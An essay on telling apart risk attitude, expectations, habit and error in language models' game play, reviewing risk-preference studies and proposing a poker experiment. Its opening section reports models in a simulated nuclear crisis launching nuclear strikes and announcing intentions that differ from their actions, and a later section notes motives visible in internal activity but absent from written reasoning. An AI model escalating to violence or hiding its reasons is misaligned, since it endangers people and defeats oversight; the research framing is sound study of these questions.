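A game with a story makes it especially tempting to describe models as bold or reckless. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. In 21 games, each leader repeatedly announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive side in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

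Payne gave each action a score, but the models saw only the descriptions. All-out conventional war scores 100, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The table shows Payne's label for each model, its average action score in games without and with a deadline, and its average forecasting error. A positive error means opponents acted more aggressively than the model had predicted.

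| Model | Payne's label | No deadline | Deadline | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | "A Calculating Hawk" | 187 | 198 | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | "Jekyll and Hyde" | 78 | 200 | +43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | "The Madman" | 183 | 180 | −55 |

The three models' averages were close together in games with a deadline, and GPT-5.2's was far from the others only in games without one. Averages don't show how erratic a model is, however. Payne also stresses that these personalities depended heavily on context.

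In games with a deadline, the player with more territory on the last turn won and the other lost. In one scenario, the prompt also ruled out partial victory. GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn of a game in that scenario. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. A player who cares only about winning would take that gamble whatever its attitude to risk.

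The deadline scenarios differed in other ways, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not have caused the whole change. In one of them, models read in the prompt that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war in this scenario, on turn four. A player who believed the prompt would have considered waiting riskier than striking. Claude, in the same scenario, doubted the intelligence reports and began by returning its forces to their original positions. The two models' situations were not identical, because Gemini's opponent had by turn four announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row. But their written reasons differ mainly in what they believed about the threat.

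The forecasts also suggest different expectations, with Gemini predicting more aggression than it met and GPT-5.2 predicting less. Payne thinks Gemini's overestimates may explain its aggressive responses. Part of the contrast comes from the opponents, since Gemini often faced the restrained GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 faced two more aggressive models. Someone who predicted the same moderate level of aggression every time would also have overestimated GPT-5.2 and underestimated its rivals.

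Some of the language about temperament came from the instructions. Payne's brief for one leader, Premier Beta, listed a high tolerance for risk, an unpredictable character and a decision style that was "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that phrase when describing its own style. One passage that Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's calculated unpredictability comes, according to its footnote, from a game between two copies of Claude, and the copy playing Beta wrote it.

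Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its characteristic behaviour in both roles, and that models with identical briefs behaved very differently. GPT-5.2 never presented unpredictability as a strategy, while Gemini did so in 29 per cent of turns. This is a good answer to the claim that the briefs alone produced the styles, but it doesn't show whether the models differed in their taste for risk or in their expectations.

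The models' statements about risk don't settle that either. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Payne quotes GPT-5.2 before a nuclear escalation: "The risk acceptance is high but rational under existential stakes". But the simulation required any model that matched or exceeded its forecast of the opponent's action to explain its "risk acceptance", so GPT-5.2 was using a term it had been given. People's statements about their boldness can also be unreliable. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026), college players named targets more aggressive than was best for them, but their serves landed, on average, closer to the best locations.

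Ranking the models by how often they reached the most extreme result would also be misleading. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice and Gemini once. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme nuclear action, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated it. With 21 games in total, two accidents are enough to change which model looks most reckless.

GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline is harder to explain as an attempt to win. It lost all four of those games against other models. On turn 40 of one game, the last possible turn, it was behind, but its stated aim was still to avoid "a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Payne suspects that training on human ratings taught it to avoid escalation. If so, winning wasn't its only goal, but it wasn't necessarily averse to risk. A player who thinks a nuclear strike is wrong will refuse to launch one even when the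 result is certain.

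## How to tell the two readings apart

A choice depends on what a player expects and how it values the results, so an experimenter can separate the two by fixing one and varying the other. In the bluff from the previous section, a player stakes 100 chips and ends with 200 if the opponent folds and none otherwise. The experimenter can state in the prompt how often this opponent folds, and vary the figure from 20 to 80 per cent. A risk-neutral player who believes the figure starts bluffing at 50 per cent, and the risk-lover starts at 35. A player who bluffs out of habit bluffs at every figure, and one who gets the arithmetic wrong may have no clear switching point.

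One check is to offer the player a lottery with the same payoffs, in a prompt that mentions no opponent. The player either keeps 100 chips or enters a draw that pays 200 with a stated probability and nothing otherwise. A player that switches to the gamble at 35 per cent in both the lottery and the game is probably risk-seeking. One that switches at 50 per cent in both, but bluffs readily when the prompt gives no fold rate, was overestimating how often its opponent would fold. One that switches at 50 per cent in the lottery but 35 per cent in the game may not be relying on the stated fold rate, or may favour bluffing for its own sake.

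The experimenter can also make risk attitude irrelevant by having each chip a player holds at the end add half a percentage point to its chance of winning a single prize. Keeping 100 chips then gives a 50 per cent chance of the prize. A bluff that leaves the player with 200 chips if it works and none if it fails gives a chance of *q*, where *q* is the probability that it works. A player that cares only about the prize should therefore bluff only when *q* is above one half, whatever its attitude to risking chips.

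The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that bluffs more than the field does.

| Change | Taste for risk | Different expectations | Habit | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the opponent's true fold rate | Still bluffs when bluffing loses chips on average | Bluffs only when the stated rate makes it profitable | Bluffs at any stated rate | Stops if the error concerned the opponent, continues if it concerns the cards or rules |
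| Offer a lottery with the same payoffs and known odds | Gambles at unfavourable odds | Gambles only at favourable odds | Chooses normally, unless the habit concerns a label or position | Does worse as the arithmetic gets harder |
| Turn chips into chances of one prize | Extra bluffs disappear | Extra bluffs remain | Extra bluffs remain | Extra bluffs remain, or new mistakes appear |
| Describe the opponent differently | Adjusts about as much as other models | Gap from other models narrows or widens | No change | No consistent change |
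| Rename or reorder the actions | No change | No change | Choice may follow the old word, letter or position | May change if a name caused the confusion |
| Compare early and late rounds | Persists once the odds are clear | Fades as evidence builds up | Persists | Persists, or grows as the record gets longer |

Several tests are needed because most of them leave two explanations possible. For example, bluffing that continues into the late rounds could come from a taste for risk or from habit, and the prize version can then separate the two. Changing the description of the opponent is the weakest test of risk attitude, since a risk-loving player also bluffs less against someone who never folds. It may also miss a belief about the option itself, such as that large bluffs generally make money. Stating the fold rate should correct that belief too, provided the model uses the information.

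### Is there a stable risk attitude to find?

A test can measure a model's risk preference only if that preference stays stable when the question changes slightly. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, and found where each model switched. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, because it gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10. GPT-4.1 scored 7.6, GPT-5.1 scored 9.3 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.5, so OpenAI's full-size models moved from risk aversion to risk neutrality.

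Rewording the question, reversing the options or changing the answer format barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was much less stable. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

Bigger changes affected more models. As the average payoff of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8 per cent of that average for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10 per cent to 24 per cent. Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.8 when choosing for a person. In 13 realistic scenarios, most models stayed close to risk-neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only when choosing a fund for teachers' pensions.

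Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steady because they calculate each option's average payoff and pick the larger. If so, their neutrality is a way of solving the problem rather than a temperament, and it may not carry over to games with unstated odds. All the gambles tested had even chances, so the results are weak evidence of how the models treat long shots.

In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) asked whether such measurements predict anything outside the laboratory. They gave 54 models eight evaluations: two surveys designed for people, two sets of lotteries and four tests based on real dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. They dropped 25 models that were too inconsistent or made too many mistakes. Another model judged which replies to the dilemmas gave riskier advice.

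Among the remaining 29 models, survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery choices did not. In one analysis, a model that scored a point higher on a seven-point survey recommended the riskier course about 5 percentage points more often. Five newer models roughly fitted the same pattern.

The lotteries failed partly because models treated small ones as arithmetic. When the prize was $10, the most common score was exactly what a model would get by always choosing the option with the higher average payoff. Models differed more clearly when prizes reached $1,000 or more, so a lottery with small stakes may show only that a model can calculate averages. This matters for poker, where most bets are small compared with the stack and the model is prompted to maximise average winnings.

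Even a well-measured attitude can reverse between tests. Fish and colleagues found that most Anthropic models were relatively bold in the surveys but cautious in the large lotteries. Claude Opus 5 rated itself 5 out of 7 for willingness to go whitewater rafting in high water, yet it preferred a sure $30,000 to a 1 per cent chance of $10 million. Grok 4.20 took that gamble, but this doesn't show that it is risk-seeking, because the gamble is worth $100,000 on average and a risk-neutral player would have taken it too.

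Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in every model they tested. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, with the first token of the reply as the answer, so the models could not reason first. Each portfolio had an expected return *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, both in per cent. The researchers fitted each model's choices with the value

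*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²),

where a larger *β* means greater risk aversion. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Take one portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and another with 12 and 40. At Qwen's estimate the riskier portfolio is worth 6.6 and the safer one 4.6, while at Ministral's the riskier one is worth −7.9 and the safer one 3.6. The two models should therefore choose differently.

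The models' choices also depended on things that should not matter. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one label. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly every model preferred one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster asked each question with the options in both orders to cancel the effect of position, and any test of a poker model should do the same.

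The disagreement over whether models are risk-averse or neutral has at least two likely causes. Buchanan and Foster mostly tested older or smaller models and gave them no room to calculate, and Mikaelson and colleagues found that early GPT models moved closer to neutral when they explained their reasoning. The subject also matters, since investment was the only realistic scenario that made otherwise neutral models cautious, perhaps because training text contains so much advice about prudent investing.

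Training can also create a risk attitude directly. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a *β* of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on questions the model had not seen.

### When words replace the odds

Even a model with a clear attitude to numerical gambles may choose differently when the prompt describes the odds in words. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested this with seven models and 35 pairs of lotteries, asking each question 256 times. They first estimated the percentage each model attached to phrases such as "highly likely". They had the model choose between a prize with a stated percentage chance and one whose chance was described only by the phrase, and found the percentage at which it chose each option half the time. They then replaced the numerical odds in the lotteries with phrases that the model had treated as roughly equivalent.

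The researchers fitted prospect theory to the models' choices. This theory of human decisions has separate parameters for risk preference, how much more losses count than equal gains, and how a person distorts probabilities. For most models, risk preference stayed fairly stable when phrases replaced numerical odds, while sensitivity to losses and the distortion of probabilities changed more. The theory fit two of the seven models poorly even with numerical odds, so their fitted parameters meant little.

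Wang and colleagues told the two reasoning models not to calculate average payoffs, so these results may not hold for models that are allowed to. They still suggest caution about applying results from lotteries to games. If a model bluffs more when the prompt calls an opponent "likely to fold" than when it gives the equivalent percentage, the wording has changed the model's choice even though the payoffs and intended odds are the same.

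Checking the fit matters just as much for other theories. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted a range of utility functions to the choices of small open models. The best one predicted 94 per cent of new choices by an instruction-tuned Llama model but only 60 per cent by a reasoning model built on Llama. Prompts also had large effects, which an experimenter could easily mistake for the model's own character. On a 13-question test of risk tolerance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 with an aggressive one and 16 with a cautious one.

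### Acting on beliefs

Both readings, a taste for risk and different expectations, assume that a player weighs its beliefs against the payoffs. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested that assumption in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models repeatedly played two-action games against an opponent who chose between the actions with fixed probabilities. The models could see the payoffs and all earlier moves, and had to reply with only the letter A or B.

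The researchers estimated each model's beliefs in two ways. They asked the model directly, and they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimated the opponent's probabilities from the model's internal activity just before it answered. The probe's estimates were usually more accurate than the model's stated ones.

The models made poor use of this information. In about 95 per cent of games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, that response would have captured 96 per cent of the possible improvement. Llama's own choices took it only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible result.

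A probe can show that information is present inside a model without showing that the model uses it as a belief. In this game, a formula similar to the probe but trained directly on the record of moves did almost as well, so the probe may have recovered little more than a count of the opponent's past choices. But best responses to the models' stated beliefs also had higher payoffs than the moves the models actually made, and that comparison doesn't depend on a probe.

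Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 90 per cent when it was the best response to the probe's estimate, but they gave B much less when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter rather than the first option on the list. In the sample prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, A is worth at most 4.4 points and B at least 7.9, so B is the better choice whatever the player believes about the opponent's next move and whatever its attitude to risk. Yet the player chose A in two of the three rounds shown.

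The researchers also pushed the models' internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent. This moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Stating the belief in the prompt had a stronger effect on choices and reduced the preference for A, but it didn't reliably raise earnings. So an experimenter who tells a model its opponent's true fold rate can't assume the model will use it well.

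Newer models may do better. Sobotka and colleagues report that the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. Poker offers many more than three actions if each bet size counts as a separate one.

### Beliefs that form during reasoning

Beliefs had a clearer influence in a model that reasoned before choosing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) followed a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model through 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five kinds of opponent, including one that always cooperated, one that chose at random and one that played tit-for-tat. The researchers stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and measured which opponent it believed it faced and what it would do.

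When the opponent always cooperated, the model's accuracy in identifying its strategy rose from 2 to 88 per cent during the reasoning. The probability of defecting, which was the best move, rose from 27 to 83 per cent. The model's beliefs tended to change before its intended move did, and the intended move usually settled only near the end of the reasoning.

Reasoning made the model play worse against tit-for-tat. The best move was to cooperate, but reasoning lowered the probability of cooperating from 71 to 35 per cent. In nearly 95 per cent of the rounds where the model's final identification of its opponent was wrong, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier.

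More rounds did not correct the mistake. The average probability the model gave to tit-for-tat fell from 56 per cent in the first ten rounds to 43 per cent in the last ten. Once the model defected, tit-for-tat defected in return, so its moves looked like those of an opponent that always defects. The prompt also showed only the latest ten rounds. The prediction that mistaken expectations fade with experience therefore does not always hold, because a player's own moves can produce evidence that seems to confirm its mistake.

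A model can also play well despite being wrong about its opponent. The model identified the random opponent only 26 per cent of the time, yet it chose the best move with a probability of 87 per cent, because it tended to defect when unsure and defection happened to be best.

### What a weak link does to the explanations

When choices follow beliefs only loosely, a habit can look like an extreme taste for risk. Suppose a model bluffs with probability *P*, where

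ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *k*(*q* − *v*) + *h*.

As in the bluff example, *q* is how often the model expects its opponent to fold, and *v* is how much it values keeping its chips. *k* measures how strongly its choices follow that comparison, and *h* is a habit of bluffing that doesn't depend on *q* or *v*.

Suppose the model is risk-neutral, with a *v* of 0.5, and has a habit of *h* = 1. If *k* is 10, the model is equally likely to bluff or not when it expects folds 40 per cent of the time. A researcher who ignored the habit would conclude that *v* is 0.4 and call the model mildly risk-loving. If *k* is only 2, the same habit makes the model bluff at least half the time even when it expects no folds, and the researcher would infer a *v* of zero, although the true *v* is still 0.5.

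A model with a small *k* may have sensible expectations and a neutral attitude to risk, yet choose a letter, a familiar word or a standard line of play largely regardless of both, so neither "risk-taking" nor "different expectations" fully describes its behavior. Varying *q* over a wide range gives an estimate of *k*, and renaming the actions can show which part of *h* comes from their labels.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

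A model's explanation can suggest which test to run, but it can't replace the test. When Opus 5 chose a pension fund in the study by Mikaelson and colleagues, it acknowledged that the riskier fund had the higher average return but argued that retirees could not afford a bad result. If that was the reason for its choice, it should choose differently when the prompt states that someone else will cover any shortfall. Similarly, if a poker model re-raises because its opponent folds too often, as it claims, it should stop when told that the opponent never folds.

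Mikaelson and colleagues also used explanations on a larger scale, by having two other models classify the replies in 13,538 cases where a model rejected the option with the higher average payoff. Most models stated an average in at least 93 per cent of their cases and rarely got it wrong. Since anyone can check the averages, this is good evidence that arithmetic mistakes did not cause most of those choices. Older models more often followed the story in the prompt rather than the numbers. But the explanations are weaker evidence about what did cause the choices, and the researchers doubt that they reveal a model's real reasons.

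In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the text of the reasoning did seem to matter. Tirapongprasert and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and found that some deletions greatly changed what the model was likely to write next. They also estimated which words the model's internal activity was pushing it towards. In one round, words related to exploitation appeared in these estimates 605 tokens before the model wrote any of them. In 68 per cent of rounds, words such as "forever" and "permanent" appeared in the estimates but never in the written reasoning.

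These unwritten words hint at a hidden motive but don't establish one. The researchers counted a word if it ranked among the top 20 candidates at any point in the reasoning, which is a low bar in a long text. They also did not test whether removing such a concept changed the move. Their findings do show that when the written reasoning doesn't mention a fear or goal, that is poor evidence that it played no part.

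Written reasoning is most useful for finding errors. If a model calls a pair of fours a flush or misstates how many chips it has left, a researcher can check the text against the actual cards and chip counts without guessing at a motive. An accurate description of the hand doesn't rule out habit, though, since a model can state every fact correctly and still choose as it always does.

### A study using Game Arena's hands

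Grok 4 is a good subject because it re-raised so often in Game Arena's poker contest. A study could start with the recorded hands, then give the model selected positions again with altered prompts.

The recorded hands can show whether Grok adapted. It met each opponent in 200 blocks of 100 hands, and began each block with no record of the opponent's play. A researcher would calculate how often each opponent folded to a re-raise, then compare Grok's re-raise rate in the first and last 20 hands of a block, allowing for the strength of its cards and the size of the opening raise. If Grok was learning how each opponent played, its rates should start similar against opponents who open in similar ways, then rise against those who fold often and fall against those who don't. If it was following a fixed habit, its rates should not diverge in this way.

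There are enough hands to detect a moderate change in how often Grok re-raises. Against an opponent that opens with 85 per cent of its hands, Grok would face about 1,700 opening raises across the first 20 hands of the 200 blocks, and about the same number across the last 20. If the decisions are roughly independent, the difference between the two re-raise rates has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a change of 5 points would be detectable.

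Ordinary re-raises are a poor test of risk attitude because the stakes are too small. The final round of betting has much larger stakes. Suppose each player has put in a third of a 100-big-blind stack, and Grok holds a hand that can't win unless the opponent folds. It can give up and keep its remaining 67 big blinds, or bet them all. To justify the bet, a risk-neutral player needs the opponent to fold at least half the time, while a player that values a stack by the square of its size needs a fold only a quarter of the time.

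The researcher could select 300 such all-in decisions from the record, including those where Grok gave up. Choosing only its bluffs would make later bluffing rates fall even if nothing else had changed, because some of those bluffs were chance choices. The model would then see each position in five versions:

1. the original prompt;
2. the original prompt with the opponent's fold rate, which the researcher varies from 20 to 80 per cent;
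3. a lottery with the same payoffs and odds;
4. the prompt from version 2, with chips converted into chances of a single prize;
5. the prompt from version 2, with the actions renamed and in a different order.

A more conventional player from the same contest, such as Claude Opus 4.5, should face the same positions to provide a baseline. In separate conversations, both models would also state their cards, the size of the pot and the cost of a bet, to identify positions they had misunderstood. With 300 positions, the difference in bluffing rates between two versions would have a standard error of at most about 4 percentage points, provided that answers to the same position aren't negatively correlated.

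If Grok bluffs more than Claude only when the prompt leaves out the fold rate, the two models probably had different expectations about how often opponents fold. If they differ in their taste for risk, the difference should appear in both version 2 and the lottery and disappear when only the prize counts. Bluffing that changes with the labels but not with the stated fold rate would suggest habit.

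This part of the study requires access to the version of Grok that played in the contest. In the recorded hands, nobody stated the odds or varied the instructions, so even a clearly unprofitable bluff could reflect a taste for risk or a wrong estimate. Grok's opponents could also see its earlier hands and may have changed their play in response.

A steady re-raise rate would not prove that Grok ignored the evidence either. In a block of 100 hands, Grok would re-raise a typical opponent only about 24 times. If that opponent folded 60 per cent of the time, the fold rate Grok observed would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Even at the end of the block, Grok could hardly distinguish this opponent from one who folded two-thirds of the time, the rate at which its weakest re-raises would break even.
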